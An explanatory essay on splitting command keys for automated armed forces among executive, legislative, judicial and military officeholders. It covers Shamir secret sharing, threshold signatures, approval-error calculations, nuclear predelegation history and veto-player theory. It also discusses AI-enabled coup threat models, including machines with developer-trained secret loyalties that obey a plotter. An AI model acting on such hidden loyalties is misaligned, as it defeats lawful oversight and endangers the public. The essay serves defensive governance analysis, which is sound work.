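# Dividing Command Keys for Automated Armed Forces Among Executive, Legislative, Judicial and Military Officeholders

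## What is a share of command authority, and why divide it?

A share of command authority is one officeholder's part in a decision that no officeholder can make alone. In proposals for automated armed forces, a share can be a piece of a cryptographic key, which has no effect until it is combined with enough other pieces. The weapons act only on orders signed with the complete key. An officeholder who has a share is called a holder, and a rule that lets any k of the n holders approve an order is called a k-of-n threshold. Under a 3-of-5 threshold, for example, a president with one share would need the agreement of two other holders, who might be legislators, judges or generals.

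Dividing command authority is meant to address a risk of replacing soldiers with machines. A leader who wants to use an army unlawfully has always needed many people to go along, and machines could remove that requirement. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument at length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, the research institute where Davidson works.

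### Soldiers as a check on their commanders

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson describes how a coup typically works without AI. A senior general sends battalions to seize important buildings, announces victory over the radio and counts on nobody objecting. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another, and so want to be on the winning side. The plotters therefore try to make each unit believe that the others have already joined. One tactic is to call the top commanders to a meeting and tell them that everyone present has agreed, so that each takes the others' silence as agreement.

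The need for soldiers' cooperation may be a weaker check on coups than it sounds. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army can win if the rest cannot find out what their colleagues think. Forethought cites more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some needing only a few battalions. But a few battalions still means a couple of thousand people, and plotters in mature democracies have rarely found even that many. Soldiers there are mostly loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Davidson mentions the friction when President Trump sought the American military's help in deterring protests.

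Davidson worries less about generals in such countries than about what political scientists call an executive coup, in which an elected head of state removes the checks on the office one by one. Venezuela is the standard case. A head of state who attempts this already lawfully commands the army but has lacked soldiers willing to help. Automation matters most here because, Davidson suggests, it might be entirely legal under current law to program military robots simply to follow the commander in chief. Forethought describes how a state could drift into this without anyone planning a coup. In its scenario, officials buy robots during a crisis that are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.

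The argument rests on a forecast of machines that can fully replace human soldiers, which Forethought says would need AI far beyond that of April 2025. The argument does not require the whole army to be automated. If a few battalions of people have sometimes been enough, a few battalions' worth of machines might be too.

### Two ways to divide control

Forethought's general rule is that no single person should control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. An appendix offers two ways to do this. One keeps the existing hierarchy and puts each lower-ranking officer in charge of a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general can move a large force only through human subordinates. The other lets a large group of weapons act as a single coordinated force, but requires several people to approve orders to it before they take effect. Bigger changes to the force's objective could need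 more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

Many small commands and joint approval protect against a coup to different degrees, though the appendix does not spell this out. Suppose a coup takes 5,000 machines. If each officer commands 50 of them, the plotter must win over 100 officers. If all 5,000 act on any order with three approvals, the plotter needs only those three, and one may be the plotter's own. These numbers are invented, but in general the number of people a plotter needs grows with the size of the force under small commands and stays fixed under joint approval. Joint approval has the offsetting advantage that approvers can come from outside the military, whereas junior officers all serve under the same general.

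Under joint approval, then, nearly everything depends on who the few approvers are, and Forethought specifies little beyond "high-ranking officials" and the possible court. Forethought calls its rules preliminary and says it is significantly uncertain about which would work best. Both arrangements are proposals and do not describe an existing force.

Divided approval addresses only one of the four routes to a military coup that Forethought describes, the one in which the command structure gives too much weight to one person's orders. The other three are hacking, secret loyalties that a developer has trained into the machines, and the rapid construction of a private force that was never subject to divided approval. Forethought proposes other measures against these, including several independent suppliers and a hard-wired off-switch.

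### American command and the state of automation

American law currently divides command by rank, and nobody in Congress or the courts has to countersign an order. The operational chain runs from the president to the secretary of defense, and then to the commander of a combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from all the services in one region or for one kind of mission. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026), a law firm's commentary, counted eleven such commands in May 2026. For nuclear weapons, the president has sole authority, the power to give a valid order alone. The restraint on a conventional order comes from the many officers and enlisted people lower in the chain who must carry it out and who may refuse if it is plainly illegal.

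How many of those people will remain is now a practical question. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), which would be the twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). But in October its start-up money depended on a budget bill that might not pass (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*). At the start of December, the Pentagon was still setting deadlines to firm up what *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described as a proposal. Southern Command (SOUTHCOM), which covers much of Latin America, had already announced its own smaller command for autonomous, semi-autonomous and unmanned systems. SOUTHCOM said the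 command's purposes ranged from action against drug cartels to disaster relief.

The sums involved have changed faster than the organization. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received $225.9 million the year before, according to DefenseScoop, a trade publication. Congress may not appropriate the full amount, and much of what it would buy is operated remotely by people. In April 2025 Forethought judged that military systems were neither autonomous nor widespread enough for someone to stage a coup by hacking them. The budget request and the new commands are much stronger evidence that the American military intends to rely on autonomous systems than that it already does.

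Congress has begun to write rules for human control of these weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill, finished in June, would require that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control, and that the systems record how they select targets. It would also bar the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the aim is human judgment and responsibility. But a single commander with a good control panel could satisfy all of these requirements, because they don't specify how many people must be in control, or which ones.

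Speed is a problem for any approval scheme. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If one trained operator cannot keep up with individual targets, five officeholders in different buildings cannot either. They would have to sign off on larger decisions instead, such as opening a campaign or sending forces into a city. For everything else they would give a standing authorization, which approves a whole class of actions in advance. The breadth of that authorization would then matter as much as the number of officeholders who signed it.

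### How a weapon could check an order

A digital signature is what would let a weapon's software distinguish a valid order from a forged one. NIST's *FIPS 186-5*, the signature standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a pair of matching keys. The private key, which its owner keeps secret, generates signatures. The public key, which anyone may know, verifies them. Software first condenses the order into a short string, the message digest, and the signing algorithm then works on that digest with the private key. If someone alters a word of the order the digest changes, and the signature no longer fits. The weapon needs to store only the public key, so an enemy who captured it and took it apart would learn how to check orders and nothing about how to sign them. (Each order would also need a serial number or an expiry date. Otherwise someone could send last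 month's order again.)

With this in place, whoever holds the private key commands the weapons, so dividing command means dividing the key. Giving each person some of the digits, the obvious method, works poorly because each person then knows part of the secret and has less left to guess. Physical locks are no better. *How to Share a Secret*, by the cryptographer Adi Shamir (1979), opens with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when six or more of them are present. That requires 462 padlocks, one to keep out each possible group of five, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

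Shamir's solution was to hide the secret in a curve. A small case with a 2-of-3 threshold is enough to see how it works. Let the secret be 7, where a real key would run to dozens of digits. A dealer, meaning whoever sets up the scheme, picks a random slope, here 3, and forms the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

where "modulo 11" means that one keeps only the remainder after division by 11. The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. The three holders receive its values at 1, 2 and 3:

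- Holder 1: f(1) = 10
- Holder 2: f(2) = 13, which leaves 2
- Holder 3: f(3) = 16, which leaves 5

Suppose holders 1 and 2 agree to act. The line goes from 10 at x = 1 to 2 at x = 2, a change of −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. The slope is therefore 3, so the value at x = 0 is 10 − 3 = 7, the secret. Either of the other two pairs of holders would get the same number.

Holder 1 alone knows only that the line has the value 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10. If it were 1, the slope would be 9, and each of the other nine possible secrets also matches exactly one slope. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, all eleven secrets remain equally likely, and holder 1 knows no more about the secret than someone without a share. A faster computer would not help, because one share contains no information about the secret. For a higher threshold k, the dealer replaces the line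 with a polynomial of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine.

In the 2-of-3 case, any two holders can block an order by refusing to sign, since the third cannot sign alone. If one holder dies or loses a card, the other two can still sign. In general, when k of n holders must sign, any n − k + 1 of them can block an order.

Turnover in office is harder to handle. Shamir observed that a dealer can issue new shares of the same secret by drawing a new curve through it. An old share then doesn't work with the new ones, but k old shares from the same issue still work together. In the 2-of-3 case, two dismissed holders who had kept copies could therefore keep signing orders until someone changed the key in the weapons themselves.

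Shamir's example was a company whose cheques need three executives' approval. Each executive inserts a card, and a machine assembles the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. This is probably good enough for cheques, but in an army the complete command key would briefly exist inside one device, where anyone who had tampered with the device could copy it. Threshold signatures avoid this by having each holder use a share to compute a partial result. Software then combines the partial results into one signature "without ever reconstructing the keys", as the abstract of the ICMC conference talk *Threshold Cryptography* (2026) puts it. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), the American standards agency invited designs whose output is interchangeable with that of the ordinary method. With such a design, a weapon could check a jointly signed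 order exactly as it would check any other.

A trusted dealer can create the shares, but the dealer then knows the whole key. Alternatively, the holders' own machines can generate the key jointly, which *Thetacrypt* (Barbaraci, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) describes as more secure but also more complex. For a government, the choice is political as well as technical, because an executive agency that acted as dealer could keep a copy of the key.

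### The limits of the guarantee

The mathematics guarantees that holders who fall short of the threshold cannot produce a valid order. This guarantee is absolute for the shares themselves, as the example shows, and very nearly absolute for the signature. Barbaraci and colleagues define an unforgeable scheme as one in which an attacker with limited computing power has only a negligible advantage. But a government cares about how its weapons behave, and the guarantee extends to that only if every weapon checks for a signature and nobody can control the weapon another way.

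Partial coverage could even make matters worse. An approval scheme needs a default for when too few holders approve, and the natural choice is for the forces to do nothing. Davidson told Filan that if a tenth of a force were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other nine-tenths did nothing by default in a constitutional crisis, the tenth would be enough for a coup. A threshold rule with this default that covered only most of an army could produce that situation, because the lawful machines would stand idle without enough approvals while the others took the capital.

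A threshold alone does not ensure that anyone has given up power. An approval rule specifies every group of holders that can approve an order, and it may give some offices more weight than others. In one of Shamir's examples, any three shares are enough to sign and the company's president holds three, so the president can sign alone without any failure in the cryptography.

Even with equal shares, the scheme only counts signatures. It cannot check whether a holder read the order, had accurate intelligence or showed any judgment. It also treats five people who reached the same view independently the same as five who belong to one party or owe their posts to one patron. Shamir thought threshold schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who must nevertheless cooperate. The key cannot create that suspicion, so it has to come from the choice of holders and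 the terms on which they serve.

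## How many holders must agree?

An approval rule can fail if the holders approve an improper order, such as one to occupy the legislature, or block a justified one, such as an order to repel an invasion. Requiring more holders to agree makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. The best number depends on how reliable the holders are and which error would do more harm, though for some orders it depends mostly on how much time there is.

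### The two errors

Suppose each of n holders approves an improper order with probability p and a justified one with probability q. Suppose also that they decide independently, so that one holder's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under a k-of-n threshold, an improper order goes through if at least k holders approve it:

P(improper order approved) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

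A justified order fails if fewer than k approve it:

P(justified order blocked) = Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to k − 1

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j holders out of n. Suppose five holders each approve an improper order 10% of the time and a justified one 90% of the time. Exactly three of them approve an improper order in 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81% of cases. Including the cases where four or five approve, the error rate under 3-of-5 is 0.86%. The results for the other rules are as follows.

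| Rule | Improper order approved | Justified order blocked | Improper order approved if one holder is the plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 5.2% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.05% | 8.1% | 0.37% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 41% | 0.01% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.02% | 2.6% | 0.13% |

The 10% and 90% figures are invented, since nobody has measured how often officeholders would approve a coup. But for any fairly reliable group, requiring a few holders to agree instead of relying on a single commander blocks few legitimate orders, and requiring unanimity blocks far more.

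Requiring a fourth signature changes the outcome only when exactly three holders approve. That happens with 0.81% of improper orders and 7.29% of justified ones, or nine times as often. If the two kinds of order are equally common, the fourth signature is worth requiring when an improper order does more than nine times the harm of a blocked justified one. By the same reasoning, a fifth is worth requiring only when the ratio exceeds 729. If justified orders are a hundred times as common as improper ones, the required ratios rise to 900 and 72,900. A coup may well be 900 times as bad as a cancelled patrol, but it is hard to argue that it is 900 times as bad as an unanswered invasion, so one signature threshold is unlikely to suit both patrols and responses to invasion.

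The last column of the table matters more for coups than the first. The basic calculation treats approval of an improper order as a mistake, but a head of state who plans a coup and holds a share will certainly sign. The plotter then needs only k − 1 of the other n − 1 holders. Under 3-of-5, this makes success six times as likely as in the basic calculation. A government that fears its own head of state should probably require one more signature than that calculation suggests.

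Adding holders can reduce both errors at once. In the table, 5-of-7 does better than 4-of-5 in every column. This result depends heavily on the assumption that holders decide independently, and a government may struggle to find seven officeholders who do so.

Requiring more holders to agree may prevent fewer errors than multiplying their individual error rates suggests, because their mistakes are not always independent. In *Nuclear Command and Control*, the security engineer Ross Anderson (2020) warns against inferring that five checks, each of which misses an error one time in ten, will together miss it only once in 100,000. In 2007 a US Air Force bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that were supposed to be dummies. The handlers' schedule was out of date, and the ground crew did not look through the portholes that would have shown them the warheads. A driver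 called in the identification numbers to a control centre where nobody checked them, and the navigator inspected only the wing without the live missiles. Anderson attributes such failures to people relying on one another and slacking off. Holders who share a party or a patron have a further reason to make the same mistake.

### Rules that name offices

A government can also base an approval rule on particular offices. Anderson gives the example of a British rule that applies if the prime minister has been assassinated. Two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals can then arm a weapon.

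Giving some people several shares is a simpler way to do this, but it can produce combinations that nobody intended. Kaskenpalo (2010), in *On Secure Workflow Decentralisation on the Internet*, describes a company like Shamir's in which three shares are enough to sign. The president has three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one. Kaskenpalo says that two vice-presidents or three executives can also sign, but does not mention that a vice-president and one executive have three shares between them too. The oversight is harmless in a company, but whoever writes such a rule for an army should work out every group that reaches the threshold.

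A system can require the president plus any two of four other officeholders by giving the president three shares and the others one each, with a threshold of five. The president can then block any order alone. Blocking an order without the president takes three of the other four, because if only two refuse, the remaining two can still sign with the president.

The Banzhaf index measures each holder's voting power under a rule that requires the president and at least two of the four other holders to approve an order. It counts how often each holder is critical, meaning that an approving group would fall short without that holder. The president can be joined by two of the others in six ways, by three in four ways and by all four in one way, which makes eleven approving groups. The president is critical in all eleven. Each other holder is critical only when signing with the president and exactly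 one of the three remaining holders, which makes three groups. The total is 11 + (4 × 3) = 23, so the president has 11/23 of the voting power, or about 48%, and each of the others has 3/23, or about 13%. Under a plain 3-of-5 rule, each holder would have 20%.

The index assumes that every combination of approvals is equally likely, as *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) makes explicit. The Shapley–Shubik index instead assumes that the holders sign in random order, and measures how often each holder's signature completes the approval. On that measure the president has 60% of the power and the others have 10% each. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) attributes the difference to how the two indices weight groups. Both indices are calculated from the rule without considering what the holders want, so neither can show that a holder who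 always agrees with the president has no power in practice.

Requiring the president's signature is poor protection. If each holder again approves 10% of improper orders and 90% of justified ones, "the president plus any two of four others" approves 0.52% of improper orders and blocks 10.3% of justified ones. A plain 4-of-5 rule does better on both counts. If the president is the plotter, requiring the president's signature lets through 5.2% of improper orders, the same as 3-of-5, because both rules then need only two more approvals. The requirement does stop the other four from commanding the forces without the president, which a constitution may require anyway.

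A rule can also require agreement from particular institutions. If it required two of three legislators and two of three judges, neither group could approve an order without the other, even unanimously. No assignment of weights can reproduce this rule. The dealer would instead split the key into two parts, both required, and then share one part among the legislators and the other among the judges.

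### The cost of reaching agreement

So far the holders have only made mistakes. Real officeholders also bargain, and the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built a theory of voting rules around that fact. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, they imagine a person choosing a rule before knowing which decisions will come up. The person faces two costs. One is the expected harm from decisions that others make against the person's interests, which they call external costs. The other is the time and effort of reaching agreement. If K members out of N must agree, the best rule is the K that minimizes

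external costs(K) + decision costs(K)

External costs fall as K, the number of holders who must agree, rises. They reach zero at unanimity, because nobody will consent to being harmed. Decision costs rise with K, and steeply so near unanimity. When the threshold is low, a proposer who faces an exorbitant demand can turn to another member. Under unanimity, each member's consent is "a monopoly of an essential resource", and each can try to extract the whole benefit of the agreement in return for it. Buchanan and Tullock expect stubborn and apparently unreasonable members to do best.

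For a 5-of-5 army, the 41% in the table is therefore probably too low, because a holder who thinks an order is justified may still refuse to sign until the president drops an investigation or funds a shipyard. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the same book, Buchanan and Tullock treat the cost of deciding as the only rational economic reason to accept less than unanimity. The two-error calculation adds another reason, because under a unanimity rule even holders who never bargain would block many justified orders by honest mistake.

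The theory fits command authority imperfectly. In Buchanan and Tullock's model, unanimity protects everyone because the voters bear the costs of their decisions. But five officeholders could unanimously agree to use force against people who hold no share of the key. A high threshold therefore protects the public only to the extent that some holder is willing to refuse on its behalf.

Their more useful point is that different kinds of decision call for different rules. They expect a rational person to insist on near-unanimity, and to accept slow decisions, where a decision could strip people of established rights. Their example is a zoning board that needs nearly all the neighbours to consent before it changes the permitted use of a property. For the ordinary business of government, the time and effort needed to reach agreement matter more, and the threshold can be lower. For an automated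 army, this suggests a much higher threshold for using the machines against the country's own citizens than for defending a ship.

### Always and never

Nuclear planners have struggled with the same two errors since the 1950s. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) describes an "always/never" dilemma in which political leaders demanded that nuclear weapons always be available, even after a surprise attack, and never be used by accident or without proper authority. Measures that served one demand often endangered the other. Leaders also wanted unusually tight civilian control, which made both demands harder to satisfy.

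Time pressure worsens the dilemma more when several holders must sign than when only one must. A holder who cannot be reached in time has the same effect on an order as one who refuses. Suppose each holder in the example can be reached in time nine times out of ten. Since a holder who is reached signs a justified order with probability 0.9, the chance of obtaining each signature is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The rate of blocked justified orders rises to 5.1% under 3-of-5, 24% under 4-of-5 and 65% under 5-of-5.

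President Eisenhower authorized some uses of nuclear weapons in advance. In 1956 he approved their use against air attack on the United States, and in May 1957 he signed a broader authorization that also covered attacks from the sea, attacks on American forces abroad and retaliation. Detailed instructions to commanders followed over the next three years. These instructions applied only until a commander could reach the president or a successor, according to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001).

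The commanders' authority depended on the type of attack. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute, show that commanders could act almost automatically against incoming bombers. Before using nuclear weapons in response to a Soviet strategic attack, they had to "make every effort" to consult the president, as far as the survival of their command allowed. If the Soviets attacked only American forces overseas, commanders who could not reach the president could strike the attacking forces but could not automatically strike Soviet territory.

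Feaver and Geers think advance authorization was better than the alternatives. Presidential succession might move too slowly if an attack killed several officials at once, while advance authorization leaves legal authority with elected leaders and can be as narrow as they wish. But a commander who is to act when communications have failed must already have everything needed to give a valid order, and can therefore make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone below. The same danger applies to cryptographic keys, because a weapon could verify the commander's signature but could not easily verify that the president was out of reach.

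Not everyone interpreted the limits as Eisenhower did. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who led Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. The record shows how carefully Eisenhower's officials drafted the limits, but there is little evidence of how well the limits would have worked, because they were never tested in a nuclear war.

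In 2026 a similar argument is under way about machines that select targets. One side wants a person to decide every lethal use. In July two Democrats and a Republican in the House introduced a bill to that effect, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), published by Rep. Don Beyer's office, would have the Pentagon identify each commander or operator responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending such a use of force. It calls for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", and the "or" might allow supervision without approval of each strike. A stricter proposal, in a June letter published by the advocacy group ARI, would have an operator approve each target with enough time and information for real judgment.

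Others, including witnesses at the September hearing that Oliverio covered, doubt that last-minute approval can amount to control. Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argued in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that by the time a person is asked to approve a strike, the software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving that person with few real options. Requiring approval at every earlier step would sacrifice the speed that makes the technology attractive. Annett and Giordano propose writing the commander's intentions and limits into the software beforehand.

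Annett and Giordano are probably right about timing, at least for fast engagements. But their solution is in effect a very large standing authorization, and it gives great power to whoever sets the limits. To control such a force, the key holders need to approve those limits and any later change to them.

### Different thresholds for different actions

Under a signature scheme, the holders would sign a standing authorization once. It might name the weapons, the permitted targets, the area and an expiry date. A single commander could then act within those limits, and the weapons would check both the holders' signature and the commander's.

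Defense against incoming weapons is the best candidate for advance authority. Feaver and Geers find the case for it much stronger here because defensive weapons have little time to work and their unauthorized use may do less damage. They reach a similar view about cyberattacks, which can do their damage before a commander has assessed the evidence. They argue that some automatic defense against cyberattacks is inevitable, but that an aggressive counterattack usually needs so much human planning that advance authority may be unnecessary. An attack abroad with automated forces will also often leave time for holders to meet, and could reasonably require three or four signatures out of five.

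Using armed machines at home calls for the highest threshold because a coup depends on this order. If the holders block a justified order, the police and other civilian services are usually still in place. Cold War planners could more easily delegate authority to use nuclear weapons defensively, partly because the weapons would explode mainly in American and Canadian airspace, away from Soviet territory. But for a government afraid of a coup, machines operating over its own territory are the main danger, and a plotter would certainly call their deployment defensive. A standing authorization for defense therefore has to exclude operations against the country's own people, however the commander describes them.

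Continuing an operation needs its own rule. If starting a campaign takes four of five signatures and ordering it to stop also takes four, any two holders can keep it going by refusing to sign the order to stop. If the original approval instead expires after 30 days and renewal takes four signatures, any two holders can end the campaign by refusing to renew it. An expiry date also works on machines that have lost contact and can't receive an order to stop.

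Some operations need to be stopped before their expiry date, so holders also need a way to stop them immediately. This should require few votes, but perhaps more than one. If each holder wrongly votes to stop a justified operation 10% of the time, letting any one of five do so would halt 41% of justified operations. Requiring two votes would cut this to 8.1%. If each holder also votes to stop an improper operation 90% of the time, a two-vote rule would fail to stop only 0.05% of them. Whether an operation can be stopped after launch also depends on the weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the commander to warn crews flying to retaliate that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. Missiles generally cannot be recalled, so their safeguards have to work before launch.

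Separate thresholds make the boundaries between classes very important. If sending armed machines into a city takes five signatures but "protecting a military base" takes one commander's, a plotter will describe the first as the second. The real threshold for an action is the lowest one for any class it can plausibly fit. Eisenhower's staff ran into this problem. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a 1958 White House analysis, observed that the draft instructions allowed defense against all parts of an attacking force, including those inside Soviet-bloc territory. It warned that with long-range weapons, such a defense could become equivalent to retaliation.

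A broad enough authorization can let a commander act alone on nearly everything that matters, even though the holders keep their shares and the cryptography works. The public might not find out. In 1964 President Johnson denied that commanders had any advance nuclear authority, although National Security Archive documents show that he had approved their instructions that March. According to Burr, the existence of such instructions did not become known until the early 1980s.

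Holders therefore need to know which authorizations are in force and how commanders use them. Members of Congress lack this knowledge today. The chair of the House Armed Services Committee told NOTUS in 2026 that he could not say whether a person was always involved in approving strikes, and that he was not looking for that level of detail. The rules are also easy to change. An expert quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise Pentagon directives without Congress. A standing authorization would be harder to change if the weapons accepted only versions that the holders had signed. Changing the thresholds should take at least as many signatures as the most restricted action. Otherwise three holders could lower the requirement for domestic use to three and then order that use.

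### Missing holders and the default

If every holder must agree, one lost key can block a decision, even among cryptographers. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, their main professional body, held an online election in which three trustees each held part of the decryption key. All three parts were needed to decrypt the result, so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee lost his part, and the association had to annul the election. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that the association would rerun the election with a 2-of-3 threshold, which protects against one lost key but lets any two trustees collude.

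An army can expect some holders to be killed, as well as some keys to be lost. If one of five holders is dead and the others behave as in the earlier example, a 3-of-5 rule blocks 5.2% of justified orders, a 4-of-5 rule blocks 34% and a 5-of-5 rule blocks them all. Anderson recommends appointing enough holders that the required number can still act after combat losses. But each additional holder gives thieves and plotters another target.

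Replacing holders who die is the obvious alternative, but it can concentrate power. Anderson warns that when a commander dies, a deputy should not end up with both halves of the key. The American line of succession could easily do this, because after the vice president it runs to the speaker of the House and then the president pro tempore of the Senate. A speaker who held a share for the legislature and became acting president would also hold the president's share, unless the rule required one of them to pass to someone else.

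Lowering the threshold to a majority of the holders who can be reached would reward a plotter for making others unreachable. If the plotter is one of five holders and detains two others, they would still need both remaining holders to agree under a fixed 3-of-5 threshold, but only one of them under a majority of reachable holders.

Emergency replacements cause a further problem if the original holders turn out to be alive. Feaver and Geers describe how passing command down a list of officials could create "multiple presidents" as communications failed and returned. Two sets of holders with valid keys could also send contradictory orders to the same machines. The weapons would need a way to identify the current set, such as a numbered list of holders signed by the previous holders. That works for planned changes but fails in an emergency that leaves too few of the previous holders to sign.

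Some rule must then determine what the machines do without a decision. Under a US plan that presidential advisers reviewed in October 1968, the death or disappearance of the president could, in certain circumstances, have led to a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. Feaver and Geers recount that the advisers wanted to allow a response against only one of the two countries, and to keep the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear. Britain leaves more to judgment. According to Anderson, its missile submarines carry arming material in safes, along with a letter from the prime minister about when to use the weapons, and the officers can fire if they agree.

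Choosing a default for an automated army is harder than choosing between attacking and doing nothing. Stopping every machine would leave none to oppose the small disloyal force that Davidson warned about. If every machine continues with its last order, a plotter who has obtained one improper approval needs only to prevent the holders from meeting again. A mixed default avoids the worst of both outcomes. Offensive operations and domestic deployments end when their approval expires, while defense against outside attack continues under a narrow standing authorization. This would still do little against a small force of rebel machines already inside the country. Opposing them would require either a new order from the surviving holders or a standing authorization to fight at home, which is the authorization a plotter would most want.

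## What does veto-player theory predict?

In political science, a veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Veto-player theory predicts which orders all the key holders would sign based on what each of them wants, whereas threshold arithmetic treats them as more or less reliable judges of whether an order is proper. The theory's main prediction is that agreement becomes harder as the holders' aims move apart, and that the number of holders matters much less.

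### Madison on means and motives

The underlying idea appears in the 1788 debate over the US Constitution. Opponents complained that the draft mixed the legislative, executive and judicial branches, which the French philosopher Montesquieu had wanted to keep separate. James Madison replied in *The Federalist 47* that Montesquieu's model was Britain, where the king could veto laws and appointed the judges. Madison read Montesquieu as objecting only when the same people held the whole power of two branches, not when one branch had partial control over another's acts. New York already allowed such partial control. Its governor, chancellor and supreme court judges sat on a council that could reject any bill within ten days, although two-thirds of each house could override the rejection.

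A government can divide military work among several institutions without giving each one a veto over operations. Suppose the legislature pays for the machines, a general commands them and a court hears complaints afterwards. The general can still launch an operation alone. Under joint approval, all three would have to consent first.

Writing the limits of each office into law is also not enough. Madison, in *The Federalist 48*, called such limits "parchment barriers" and described how they had failed in two states. One was Virginia, whose constitution declared the branches separate but left judges and executive officials dependent on the legislature for their pay, and some for their posts. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, reported that the legislature had decided matters that belonged to the courts and was getting used to directing the executive. He added that 173 despots in the legislature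 would be as oppressive as a single one.

Pennsylvania, whose executive was a large council, is the more awkward example for joint command. Madison thought such a body would risk unauthorized measures more freely than one person or a few would, because no member bore individual responsibility and each took confidence from the others. Five holders might likewise sign an order that none would have given alone. A threshold signature that looks like an ordinary one does not show who took part, so the system would need a separate record of each holder's approval.

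In *The Federalist 51*, Madison proposed giving the officials of each branch the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. A share of a command key gives officeholders the means, but their motive depends on how they get the office and what they would lose if they were removed from it. Madison wanted members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others, and to depend on them as little as possible for pay. He also doubted that an absolute veto would work well, because its holder might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

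### Which orders would every holder sign?

Madison described motives in general terms, whereas George Tsebelis's *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) represents them as positions in a policy space. Each veto player has an ideal policy and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it. The policies that can replace the status quo are called its winset. When every veto player must agree, the winset contains only the policies that all of them prefer to the status quo, and if it is empty, the status quo remains.

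In a simple example, military force runs on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (all-out war). Three holders favour levels 2, 5 and 9, and an order needs all three signatures. If the current level is 4, the holder at 2 wants less force and the other two want more, so the level cannot change. If the current level is 0, all three can agree on any level up to 4. The holder at 2 would reject anything higher, because it would be further from 2 than 0 is, though the other two would accept more.

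| Current level | Holder at 2 accepts | Holder at 5 accepts | Holder at 9 accepts | All three accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 4 | up to 10 | up to 10 | up to 4 |
| 4 | 0 to 4 | 4 to 6 | 4 to 10 | no change |
| 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 |

A fourth holder at 6 would change nothing in the last column. Under what Tsebelis calls the absorption rule, a veto player whose position lies between those of the others adds no constraint. The holder at 5 was already redundant. A government could go from two holders to twenty without making any order harder to approve, provided the newcomers all stood between 2 and 9. With one new holder at 1, however, the highest level that everyone would accept from a standing start would fall from 4 to 2.

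The distance between key holders' preferences therefore matters more than the number of holders. Two holders who prefer levels 2 and 9 can block a change from any level between those points, whereas ten holders whose preferences run from 4 to 6 can block a change only from levels within that range. If a head of state fills the posts with people who share the same aims, or if one party controls them all, many holders may restrain the executive no more than one would.

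Absorption accounts for holders' preferences but not their mistakes, so a redundant holder may still be the one who notices that the intelligence is forged. Holders may also disagree about more than the amount of force. Suppose an operation is under way at level 5 with strict legal limits, and the holders at 2 and 9 both want to drop the limits. A judge who favours level 5 but wants to keep the limits can block that change. When policies differ in several ways, Tsebelis's rule absorbs a veto player only if the others' positions surround that player's position. The judge is not absorbed here because both of the other holders want to drop the limits.

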